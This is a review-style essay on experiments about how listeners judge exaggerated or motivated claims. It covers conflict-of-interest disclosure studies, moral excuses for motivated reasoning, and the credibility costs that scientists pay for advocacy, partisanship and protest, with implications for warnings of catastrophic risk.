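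Disclosure can also change what speakers say. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

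Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some sessions with this conflict of interest, the estimator saw a note about it in large type under the suggestion. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The gap between the private estimate and the suggestion therefore measures strategic exaggeration, in dollars instead of probabilities.

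Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, includes a second version with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Here each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. These are the averages for advisers who gained from high guesses:

| | Coins, motive hidden | Coins, motive disclosed | Houses, motive hidden | Houses, motive disclosed |
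|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $16.79 | $16.95 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Exaggeration | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's guess | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

(The exaggeration row differs slightly from the gap between the first two rows because some answers were missing.)

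Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration in the coin experiment and raised it by almost two-thirds in the house experiment. The house estimators discounted the advice by about $11,000 when they didn't know the motive and by about $26,000 when they did, or roughly a third and a half of the exaggeration, respectively. But this extra discount was smaller than the roughly $20,000 that advisers had added, so estimators' guesses were at least as high with disclosure as without it, and they earned less. The rise in guesses was not statistically significant in either experiment, but the fall in earnings was significant for the houses and just short of significance for the coins.

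As Cain acknowledges, people in the coin experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it could make a guess worse. The second experiment, which used house prices, did not have this problem and is therefore better evidence.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. They may have expected the estimators to discount the advice and exaggerated more to compensate, as speakers do in Kartik's model. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. Either reason could apply to a campaigner whose audience knows what the campaigner wants. In Kartik's model, though, listeners undo the exaggeration wherever the scale leaves room, while Cain's estimators undid only about half of it.

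Knowing that someone is trying to manipulate an answer may not help at all. Cain and Moore gave 112 students general-knowledge questions, each with a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one or that it was random. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

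Comparison seems to be a more effective remedy. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. For a risk estimate, this would mean hearing "20%" from a campaigner together with a figure from someone with no stake in the answer, though such a person may not exist.

### When the listener would rather not doubt

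Listeners also have motives. In Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment on unwelcome doubts, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and had to tell the receiver something true about it, which could be a range. If a sender who wants the receiver to guess low says "between 1 and 3", a sceptical receiver should guess 3, because a sender who saw a 1 or a 2 could have given a narrower range.

Receivers guessed a number, which for some was their own rank in a group of five on an intelligence test, with 1 the best, and for others was a meaningless rank. The researchers recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, and scored each guess from 0, for the end of the range that the sender would prefer, to 1, for full scepticism. When the sender wanted a low number, receivers averaged 0.58 for a meaningless rank and 0.47 for their test rank, where scepticism meant admitting to a worse result. When the sender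 wanted a high number, scepticism about the test rank was flattering, but receivers were not significantly more sceptical than they were about a meaningless rank.

Most people would prefer a catastrophe to be unlikely. If the result carries over, they would be too trusting of a company that calls a risk "under 10%" and only ordinarily suspicious of an activist who calls it "at least 5%". But this is a large extrapolation from an experiment about intelligence tests, and a committed campaigner might react to both claims in the opposite way. The experiment also tested how listeners interpret vague but true statements, not inflated numbers.

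Receivers averaged only about 0.6 even when their self-image was not at stake. Those who scored higher on the intelligence test were more sceptical, which suggests that some people miss a slant because it is hard to work out.

### When listeners learn how earlier claims turned out

Experiments on confident speakers are more encouraging about what listeners can learn from mistakes. Researchers vary how sure a speaker sounds and whether the speaker turns out to be right. The speakers don't exaggerate probabilities, but listeners have the similar problem of deciding whether a speaker knows as much as they claim.

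Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses to a car accident. As the British Psychological Society describes the experiment, participants at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

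In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. People trusted witnesses whose confidence matched their accuracy. This is close to what forecasters call calibration, but participants judged it from only a few statements.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that accurate advisers benefited from sounding confident, while confident advisers who proved inaccurate had low credibility. But when feedback on an adviser's accuracy was unavailable or costly, participants went back to trusting confident advisers. People who hear a warning about a disaster decades away are in a similar position, and may have little to judge it by except how sure the speaker sounds.

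Feedback does not always help, even when it is quick and precise. In the later rounds of Cain's two experiments, estimators learned the true values of some earlier jars or houses. This did not significantly reduce their overestimates in either experiment, and the coin estimators earned slightly less in the rounds with feedback ($1.35) than in those without it ($1.64). The experiments included only a few feedback rounds, and people may need more. Cain also points out that advisers learn from feedback too, including how much exaggeration they can get away with.

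Other researchers found that feedback did make disclosure work. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and attribute the disagreement to what the feedback revealed. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers suggested figures outside it. Estimators who later learned the true value could see that these advisers had lied. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang let investors punish bad advisers, and the punishment always reached an adviser who had given advice outside the true range. The advisers in Cain's own research had much vaguer information, so an estimator who received bad advice could not tell whether the adviser had lied or made a mistake.

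Cain and Banker argue that real advisers, such as doctors with ties to drug companies, are usually in the vaguer situation, and that many of them believe their own biased advice. Their review is not neutral, because it defends Cain's earlier work against critics, but the designs do differ. People who forecast catastrophes have even more room for doubt than Cain's advisers, since honest warnings of a 20% risk are usually false alarms.

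Thaler and colleagues suggest that speakers who care about their reputation might use vague words even more, because events can more easily expose a distorted number. But reputation can also restrain speakers. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) found that leaders in an investment game held back some advice that might have benefited them, in order to keep their followers' trust.

A claim can still affect people's beliefs after it is exposed as false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false numbers changed beliefs little or not at all, while false stories had a substantial lasting effect. A vivid account of a worst case might therefore keep influencing people after it is corrected more than an inflated percentage would.

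A speaker's track record helps listeners most when each claim soon proves right or wrong, and when a wrong claim could not have been an honest mistake. Forecasts of rare disasters usually meet neither condition. A long list of them can still show that someone's probabilities run too high, but not whether that person believed them, since motivated reasoning could lead a sincere forecaster to the same estimates as one who exaggerated on purpose.

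## Experiments on how people decide that a belief is motivated

A listener who can't check a risk estimate may still suspect that the speaker is exaggerating strategically or sincerely holds a motivated belief. Psychologists have studied what raises these suspicions by varying the speaker's interests, the speaker's tone, the listener's own disagreement or the moral appeal of the belief. No speaker in these experiments inflates a probability, so the experiments can show how people attribute motives but not how well they detect exaggeration.

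### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

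In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students read a mayoral candidate's speech about a company that was polluting a river. Some expected a slant because of the candidate's background, and others because he might want to please an audience with strong views. He was more persuasive when he went against the expectation. Students tended to think him insincere when he said what his audience wanted to hear, but biased rather than dishonest when his speech fitted his background. So people can distinguish bias from insincerity, at least when an experimenter gives them the relevant facts.

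It makes sense to use this cue. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is high. A campaigner would warn about it in 95% of cases where it is high and 60% of cases where it is low. A company scientist, who would suffer for speaking out, would warn in 30% of the high cases and 3% of the low ones. The campaigner's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 28%, and the scientist's should raise it to 71%. The campaigner's silence should lower the estimate to 3%, while the scientist's should lower it only to 15%.

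The listener has to know what the speaker's interest is, though. A company head who calls the company's product dangerous may be speaking against their own interest or advertising how powerful the product is. People have had to make this judgement about AI companies.

### Tone

*Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* describes an experiment that König ran with Regina Jucks on 270 German university students. They read a post on an online health forum in which a man explained how researchers had combined brain scans with AI to work out what people were seeing. All the students got the same facts, but for about half of them the post also included excited remarks, such as that one result was "simply groundbreaking". The man introduced himself as either a university scientist or a lobbyist for the imaging industry.

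Enthusiasm made the man less credible, though the researchers had expected the opposite. On scales from 1 to 7, students rated him 3.85 for manipulativeness when he was enthusiastic and 2.70 when he was neutral. Enthusiasm also lowered his rating for expertise from 5.44 to 4.90 and the credibility of his information from 5.11 to 4.48. His employer mattered much less. The lobbyist seemed slightly more manipulative than the scientist (3.44 against 3.13), but students found their information about equally credible, even though 86% of the students could say afterwards whom the man worked for.

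Enthusiasm also lowered the scientist's integrity rating, from 4.79 to 4.28, but did not change the lobbyist's. Perhaps students expected a lobbyist to sound enthusiastic.

The students inferred a motive from wording that had no bearing on the facts. People can be sincerely excited, and someone who wants to exaggerate can do it in a calm voice, so a listener who relies on tone will suspect some honest speakers and trust some dishonest ones. The man in the forum was delighted, though, and people might react differently to a frightened speaker. In earlier research that König reviews, people had less trust in speakers who used aggressive language, and accepted an article more readily when its claims were tentative.

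### Disagreement and the bias blind spot

Of the cues that a belief is motivated, disagreement requires the least information. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to think that biases such as wishful thinking affect them less than they affect others. Richard West and colleagues later found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability also had this blind spot. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do, but look for bias in themselves by searching their own thoughts, where it often leaves no sign.

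People also tend to assume that anyone with the same information would reach the same conclusion, so they infer that someone who disagrees is badly informed or biased. Glenn Reeder and colleagues found in 2005 that people attributed worse motives to those who disagreed with them on subjects such as the American invasion of Iraq. By the same habit, someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% will suspect each other's motives. Yet sincere people can easily differ by that much, and the wording of a question can move their estimates much further.

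### Motives that people excuse

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that many people don't consider motivated reasoning a fault when the motive is moral, although accusing someone of it assumes that it is.

In their first experiment, 839 American adults each read one of six stories in which the evidence supported one belief but loyalty, kindness or respect favored another. In one story, a newlywed learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants first estimated what an impartial AI would conclude from everything the character knew, and then said what the character ought to believe. The last column of this table gives the share of participants who recommended a belief outside the range they thought the evidence allowed.

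| Hopeful belief | Chance the evidence supports | Chance the character ought to believe | Recommended going beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A husband will survive his cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A friend is innocent of drug possession | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| A badly behaved pupil will behave well | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| A stranger is not dangerous, despite local racial statistics | 30% | 39% | 14% |
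| A woman at a surgical practice is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| All stories | 31% | 41% | 17% |

Overall, 53% of participants thought the character should believe something more hopeful than the evidence best supported. Some also said the evidence itself allowed the character a more hopeful estimate than the AI. The average upper limit was 54% for the character and 50% for the AI, while the average lower limit was 19% for both.

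The second experiment, with 1,021 people, compared two characters who had shared all their information. One was close to the person their beliefs concerned, such as a husband or a good friend, and felt a moral duty to be hopeful. The other was more distant and simply preferred the hopeful view. Participants rated how justified and permissible each belief was on a 7-point scale. When both characters chose the hopeful belief, participants rated the close character's belief 5.02 and the distant character's 4.34. When both accepted the evidence, the ratings were 5.04 and 5.30, so participants judged realism slightly more harshly in the close character.

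Participants might have assumed that a husband knows things about his marriage that he can't put into words. Cusimano and Lombrozo therefore repeated the marriage story and kept only the 142 of 233 people who thought the husband and his friend had nearly the same evidence. These people put the chance of divorce at a little under 60%. They still rated the husband as more justified in believing the chance was 0% (5.24) than in believing it was 70% (4.05). They rated the two beliefs about equally justified for the friend.

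### Noticing the motive in oneself

Psychologists have usually assumed that motivated reasoning depends on self-deception, because people would correct it if they noticed it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) tested this assumption in a further set of studies, reported in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*.

In the first surveys, 122 and 225 people said whether they believed claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will", how far their evidence favoured each claim, and whether believing it would make them better or more helpful people. They believed 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and 17% of the rest. But among the fifth of claims they rated as most morally valuable to believe, they believed 43% of those they thought their evidence did not favour, and mostly felt justified in doing so.

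A survey can't show whether people are right about their own bias, so the researchers next ran an experiment designed to bias them. Two published studies of tipping in Houston restaurants had used similar methods, but one reported that ethnic minorities left smaller tips and the other reported no difference. Each of 1,070 participants read about one of the studies, and learned either only its methods and aims or its results as well. Learning the result lowered the rated quality of the study that found a difference from 3.84 to 3.49 on a 7-point scale, while ratings of the other study were about the same either way (3.63 and 3.65). Participants then rated how much their views on respect for race had influenced them. The average was 4.24 among those who had learned the unwelcome result and 3.59 among those who knew only that study's methods and aims. Overall, 74% said their views had influenced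 them the right amount.

A third study asked 700 people to rate other participants' bias as well as their own. Only 53% accepted the finding that Black people tipped less, while 70% accepted the finding of no difference, although participants' earlier guesses had leaned slightly towards a difference. Participants rated others as more biased than themselves (4.48 against 3.77), which is the usual bias blind spot. Those who rejected the unwelcome finding showed almost no such gap, rating the influence of respect at 4.54 for themselves and 4.59 for others.

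The fourth study is the most relevant to risk because it examined which mistake people most wanted to avoid. The 800 participants read about Dutch research on 70 adolescents who took puberty blockers for gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex assigned at birth). Half learned that the adolescents' psychological functioning had improved, and half learned that their dysphoria had not. People who worried more about treatment that a teenager might regret were less likely to accept the encouraging finding and more likely to accept the discouraging one, whatever they had guessed beforehand. People who worried more about teenagers missing treatment they needed did the reverse. Both groups tended to cite the worry that had swayed them, and more than three-quarters of participants said they had given each worry the right weight.

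In *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff (2025) found that people who approved of letting social and emotional goals guide their beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while people who disapproved did not. But when the motive was moral, even people who said they cared only about evidence began to treat favourable anecdotes as evidence. A campaigner's claim to follow only the evidence may therefore be accurate when personal gain is at stake, but not when the cause is.

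### What this implies for a warning

In the 2020 experiments, the moral belief was always the hopeful one. Accepting a warning of catastrophe means expecting something worse, and often thinking worse of a company or a government, so applying the results to warnings is a guess.

People can approve of the motive behind an estimate without accepting the estimate. Participants who thought that the newlywed should put his chances at 68% still thought that his evidence supported 49%. Similarly, people might think it decent of a campaigner to believe in a 20% risk while believing in a 5% risk themselves. Approval may make the evidence seem slightly stronger, though. In the second experiment, participants rated the same evidence for the hopeful belief at 3.87 when the close character held the belief and 3.37 when the distant one did.

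Expectations of loyalty could also work against someone who gives a warning. If people think less of a husband for being realistic about his marriage, colleagues may think less of an employee who is pessimistic about their company, even while outsiders find the warning more convincing because it goes against the employee's interest.

The study of feared mistakes suggests how a sincere alarmist might reason. Someone who thinks that missing a catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm may knowingly accept frightening evidence too easily and call this caution. Caution is a good reason to act on a small probability, such as by evacuating a town over a 5% chance of a flood, but it is not a reason to raise the estimate.

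Some people believe a higher probability than they think their evidence supports. A sincere probability reflects only accuracy, so their sincere number is the one they think the evidence supports. If they announce the higher number to move an audience, they are exaggerating strategically, even though they could truthfully say "I believe it". An interviewer could look for the gap by also asking what an impartial person with the same information would conclude, as Cusimano and Lombrozo did in their first survey. A speaker determined to mislead would give the same number twice, but a campaigner who had never separated the two might give different ones.

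### Whether the attributions track real bias

When people attribute bias to themselves, they seem to be partly right. The best evidence is the tipping experiment, because it randomly chose which of its 1,070 participants read the unwelcome result. Self-reported influence rose in the group whose judgements had shifted, but not for a similar bias about sex, which was irrelevant to the findings. The third study is weaker evidence. Participants who rejected the unwelcome finding reported more bias than those who accepted it (4.54 against 3.60), but they may have inferred their bias from their own answer. Average self-ratings were almost identical after the unwelcome finding (4.02) and the welcome one (4.05). Cusimano and Lombrozo say only that people are sometimes ignorant of their biases and sometimes not.

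The participants rated other people's bias almost the same after the unwelcome finding (4.65) as after the welcome one (4.61), though acceptance of the two findings differed by 17 percentage points. They hadn't seen anyone else's answers, so they were presumably relying on a general belief that other people are biased.

That belief is reasonable, since motivated reasoning is common, but it doesn't help identify which people are biased. The forum readers saw manipulation in a few excited phrases, and Reeder's participants saw bad motives in people who disagreed with them. To test attributions properly, researchers would have to give only some speakers a motive, show all the speakers' reasoning to judges on both sides of the question, and see whether the judges picked out the motivated speakers or just the ones they disagreed with.

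### When an accusation is justified

People who accuse others of motivated reasoning can be biased too, and Yim argues in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning* that this makes the accusation hard to defend. Suppose two people have the same information about climate change but disagree. One looks for bias in their own thinking, finds none, and concludes that the other must be biased. But if introspection can't detect some biases, finding none is weak evidence, and the other person can make the same argument in return.

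The accuser therefore needs outside evidence. If people depend on each other for their knowledge of the world, the accuser has to get that evidence from others, and must then explain why the opponent isn't one of the people worth asking. If the accuser replies that only experts count, someone still has to decide who the experts are. Yim concludes that nobody can consistently hold all three views: that it makes sense to accuse others of motivated reasoning, that some biases are hidden from introspection, and that factual knowledge depends on other people. The two people may also disagree simply because they learned different ways of collecting and weighing evidence, in which case both could be reasonable.

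This demands too much certainty. An accuser can say that someone else is probably biased without first proving that they are unbiased themselves, as long as they have evidence that would look different if the other person were unbiased. Yim also grants that the puzzle disappears if people can find their own biases by looking hard enough, and the tipping and puberty-blocker studies suggest that they sometimes can when the motive is moral.

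Yim discusses the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think themselves mistaken, but objects that it is unclear what counts as independent. For risk estimates, the most useful requirement is that the reason should not depend on already knowing the size of the risk. "The risk is obviously tiny, so anyone who says 20% must have an agenda" fails this requirement. Pointing out that a campaigner cited an expert survey when its median was 20%, but called such surveys worthless when the next one's median was 1%, meets the requirement. The tipping experiment exposed bias in the same way, by keeping the methods the same and changing the result.

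A speaker's stake in a belief is weaker evidence that the belief is motivated than it looks, because the belief can come before the motive. Someone who sincerely concludes that a technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster will quite likely start campaigning against it, and may then build a career on the campaign. An accuser who says the career produced the estimate has the order of events backwards. It helps to know what the person said before they had anything to gain. If their estimate was already 20%, the career can't have caused it, though it may have made them less willing to change it.

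Accusers also tend to draw too strong a conclusion. If an accuser shows that a speaker would have raised the alarm whatever the evidence was, then the alarm is not evidence about the risk, and listeners should return to the estimate they held before they heard it rather than a lower one.

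## Experiments on what advocacy and alarm cost a speaker

Many climate scientists stay out of public campaigns because they fear that people will stop believing them. Researchers have tested this fear by showing readers different versions of a scientist, usually an invented one. In one version he might recommend a policy, support a political party or help to block a railway line, and in another he sticks to the facts. Readers then rate how much they trust him.

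These experiments vary advocacy, partisanship, protest, gloomy wording or openness about doubts. None compares a speaker who states an honest probability with one who inflates it, so they are only indirect evidence of how much exaggeration harms a speaker. They are still useful because people who exaggerate a danger usually want something done about it, and an audience can at least see that.

### What the questionnaires count as trust

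The most common questionnaire asks readers to rate a scientist on nine qualities. Three concern competence (expert, intelligent, competent), three concern integrity (honest, trustworthy, sincere) and three concern goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about society). John Kotcher and colleagues shortened it from a list of 18. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) used the same nine with Dutch readers. Both teams averaged the nine ratings into one credibility score.

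An average can hide changes that offset each other. If the three integrity ratings each fall by half a point and the three goodwill ratings each rise by half a point, the score stays the same. A listener who wants to know whether a speaker really believes "20%" would care much more about the fall in integrity ratings than the rise in goodwill ratings. The list also has no item for objectivity.

Other studies use different measures. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) used 16 pairs of opposites, such as honest and dishonest, and measured expertise, integrity and benevolence separately. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) used a single credibility rating from 0 to 10. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) measured how much people trusted the scientist as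 a source of information about climate change, which is the closest of the three to asking whether they would believe a number the scientist gave.

To compare results across scales, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. With an effect size of 0.2, about 58% of people in the higher group score above the lower group's average, and with an effect size of 0.6, about 73% do.

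### Recommending a policy

The best-known experiment found that advocacy did almost no harm to the speaker's credibility. In 2014, Kotcher's team at George Mason University showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people.

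The six versions of the post ranged from a report of new evidence to a call for a particular policy. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that readers found Wilson as credible when he called for action, or for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he described new evidence. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

Readers considered all six posts more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test partisan advocacy. They never saw the interview itself. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other readers did, whatever he posted. In the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner warns against taking the findings as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

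Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) then tested whether nuclear power had been a problem because it is controversial. In *Controversy matters*, they gave 2,453 American adults an extract from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions described only the dangers. Others added either a mild proposal or one that an earlier group of readers had judged more controversial. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's average rating on an eight-point scale, compared with the article without a proposal. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

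| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical marijuana | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal building | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | Regulation | +0.01 |

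(The scale should have had seven points, but the survey software showed eight buttons. The mistake was the same for everyone, so it should not affect the comparisons much.)

Wilson's credibility changed most when he proposed compulsory flu shots, with an effect size of about 0.27. Controversy alone does not explain the changes, because he gained credibility by proposing limits on coastal building. Beall and colleagues suggest that people reacted differently because a vaccine mandate affects everyone's body, while few people own land by the sea.

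Beall and colleagues also asked readers why Wilson had written the article. On every topic, any proposal made readers surer that he wanted to persuade people, but those who thought so rated him about the same or slightly higher. The proposal for compulsory flu shots made readers less sure that he wanted to serve the public and surer that his politics had influenced him. On all four topics, readers who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so readers who already liked Wilson may have credited him with better motives.

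All the versions on a given topic contained the same frightening facts. For example, every flu article said that the disease was "even more dangerous and costly than once believed". The experiment therefore compared alarm with alarm plus a proposal, so it can't show how much the alarm itself hurt his standing.

Emily Vraga and several of the same researchers studied that question in 2018 for scientists who only gave information about risks. According to Dablander and colleagues' summary, describing the dangers of a politically charged subject can change a scientist's credibility, depending on the reader's politics. This happened with marijuana but not with climate change.

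In 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues asked people in the United States and Germany whether climate scientists should actively advocate particular climate policies, and 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans said they should. According to van Sebille and colleagues, Cologna's team found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to be acting in society's interest. People apparently thought the scientist held a motivated belief, not that the scientist was lying. This is a milder accusation, but it still gives listeners a reason to adjust the scientist's risk estimate downward.

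In the Dutch experiment, advocacy raised credibility. Van Sebille and colleagues had 996 people in January 2025 read one of two versions of a text from a website where scientists answer questions from the public. In both, a fictional professor explained why gardens with plants are better for the climate than tiled ones. He kept to the facts in the neutral version, but in the other he also gave his opinions, told everyone to "get rid of those garden tiles!" and described removing his own.

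The advocate scored higher, though all the averages were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The p-value of 0.005 implies an effect size of about 0.18, or a sixth of a point. Readers rated him as more intelligent, honest, concerned for society and, above all, sensitive, but they were no more likely to feel they should do something about their own gardens.

The advocate also admitted that the exact impact of climate policy is difficult to calculate, and he had evidently followed his own advice. Either his openness about doubts or his personal example might have earned him the extra credibility, so the result may not apply to a campaigner who hides doubts to sound more alarming. Gardens are also among the least controversial topics in climate policy, yet readers who worried little about climate change still tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor.

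Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland got a less favourable result in an online experiment with about 1,900 Americans, reported in 2020. According to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), people who read that individual behaviour or public policy had to change tended to trust climate scientists less. The messages did not feature a likeable professor setting an example.

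### Sounding persuasive when people expect information

Results are also mixed because people have different ideas about a scientist's job. In *Communicating climate science*, Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) changed those ideas before measuring trust. *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary by the environmental education association NAAEE, describes both of their experiments in detail.

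In the first experiment, 57 people read either that climate scientists mainly aim to inform the public or that they mainly aim to persuade it. Those who read about persuasion trusted climate scientists less and were less willing to take environmental action, even though they had not read any claim by a scientist.

In the second experiment, 114 people read one of the same two descriptions and then a text about the consequences of climate change. One version listed facts. The other listed the same facts, each after a false claim that it corrected, which made the text more argumentative. People who expected information responded better to the plain list, and people who expected persuasion responded better to the argumentative text.

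A persuasive message seems to reduce trust in the speaker when it surprises people, and a speaker who campaigns openly may lose less trust than one who claims to be neutral and then starts campaigning. But there is little evidence for this. An experiment with 57 people in two groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, several times larger than most of the differences that later researchers found. Small experiments that do find an effect often overestimate it.

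The participants also knew only what they had read about scientists in general, and the facts were the same in both texts. People who expect persuasion may not expect inflated numbers. A listener might be happy to hear a campaigner argue for flood defences but still feel cheated to learn that the campaigner had doubled the estimated chance of a flood.

### Taking a political side

Scientists lose more credibility by engaging in party politics than by giving policy advice. Alabrese and colleagues showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of invented scientists, each with a short biography and a real Twitter post. The profiles ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, with a neutral one in the middle. The table shows how credible participants found each scientist compared with the neutral one.

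| Scientist's posts | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Most of the loss in credibility came from readers of the opposing party. Democratic readers did not penalise Democratic scientists. Republican readers preferred a moderate Republican scientist to a neutral one but trusted a strong Republican a little less. The size of the penalty for strongly Republican scientists may partly reflect the posts used, since the Republican and Democratic posts may not have been equally extreme. Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people and got the same main results. In a sample of 135 journalists, participants rated Republican scientists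 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be chance.

The researchers also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment had found. In Stephen Morris's model, an honest adviser who fears for their reputation may understate a danger. If scientists overestimate how much speaking out will damage their reputations, they will hold back more than they need to.

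Scientific journals have also lost trust through advocacy. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election, and Floyd Zhang later tested how the endorsement affected voters. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that about 2,000 voters read the endorsement and another 2,000 did not. Reading it barely changed voters' opinions of the candidates, but it made Trump supporters trust *Nature* much less. Zhang's *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* reports that Trump supporters also became less likely to read public health information from the journal. Their trust in American scientists fell considerably less than their trust in *Nature*.

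Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reran Zhang's analysis in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and obtained the same results apart from trivial differences. They checked the calculations but did not run a new experiment. They note that the effects were larger among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse anyone. Rabinovich and colleagues likewise found that people lost the most trust when a speaker broke their expectations.

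Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues followed with three experiments on the 2020 and 2024 elections, involving 6,281 people and reported in *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science*. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with extracts from its endorsement. Pielke describes the results in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*. Those who read the endorsement trusted science less and were more likely to think it biased and to believe that scientists' values shape their findings. In the 2020 experiments they also believed more conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Trust fell among conservatives and moderates, while liberals' responses were small and not statistically significant.

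Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of partisan science, doesn't object to scientists speaking their minds, but he argues that a journal has more to lose than an individual because it claims to serve everyone. The experiments fit his claim about journals, although none of them compared a journal's endorsement with an individual scientist's. They also provide little evidence about risk estimates. After a journal endorses a candidate, readers know whose side it is on and may discount its next warning without suspecting any particular figure in it.

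### Joining a protest

The experiments suggest that protest mostly makes a speaker less believable. This conflicts with models of costly signals, which suggest that protest should make a warning more believable because it shows that the speaker takes the danger seriously, sometimes at some personal sacrifice.

Thürmer and colleagues showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers saw the activist as slightly less competent (an effect size of 0.15) and slightly more hypocritical (0.10), but they agreed with both scientists about equally and found them equally moral.

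The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist who organised protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains with one who taught and did research. The arrested scientist lost much more credibility, with effect sizes of 0.63 for expertise, 0.47 for integrity and 0.67 for benevolence. Trust in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in other scientists in the field also fell, with an effect size of 0.25.

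Dablander and colleagues gave 2,856 Americans a newspaper-style article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. Some versions mentioned an environmental scientist who endorsed the protest or took part in it. Readers trusted the scientist about as much when he took part as when he only endorsed it, and if anything slightly more. Mentioning a scientist did not change their trust in environmental scientists in general.

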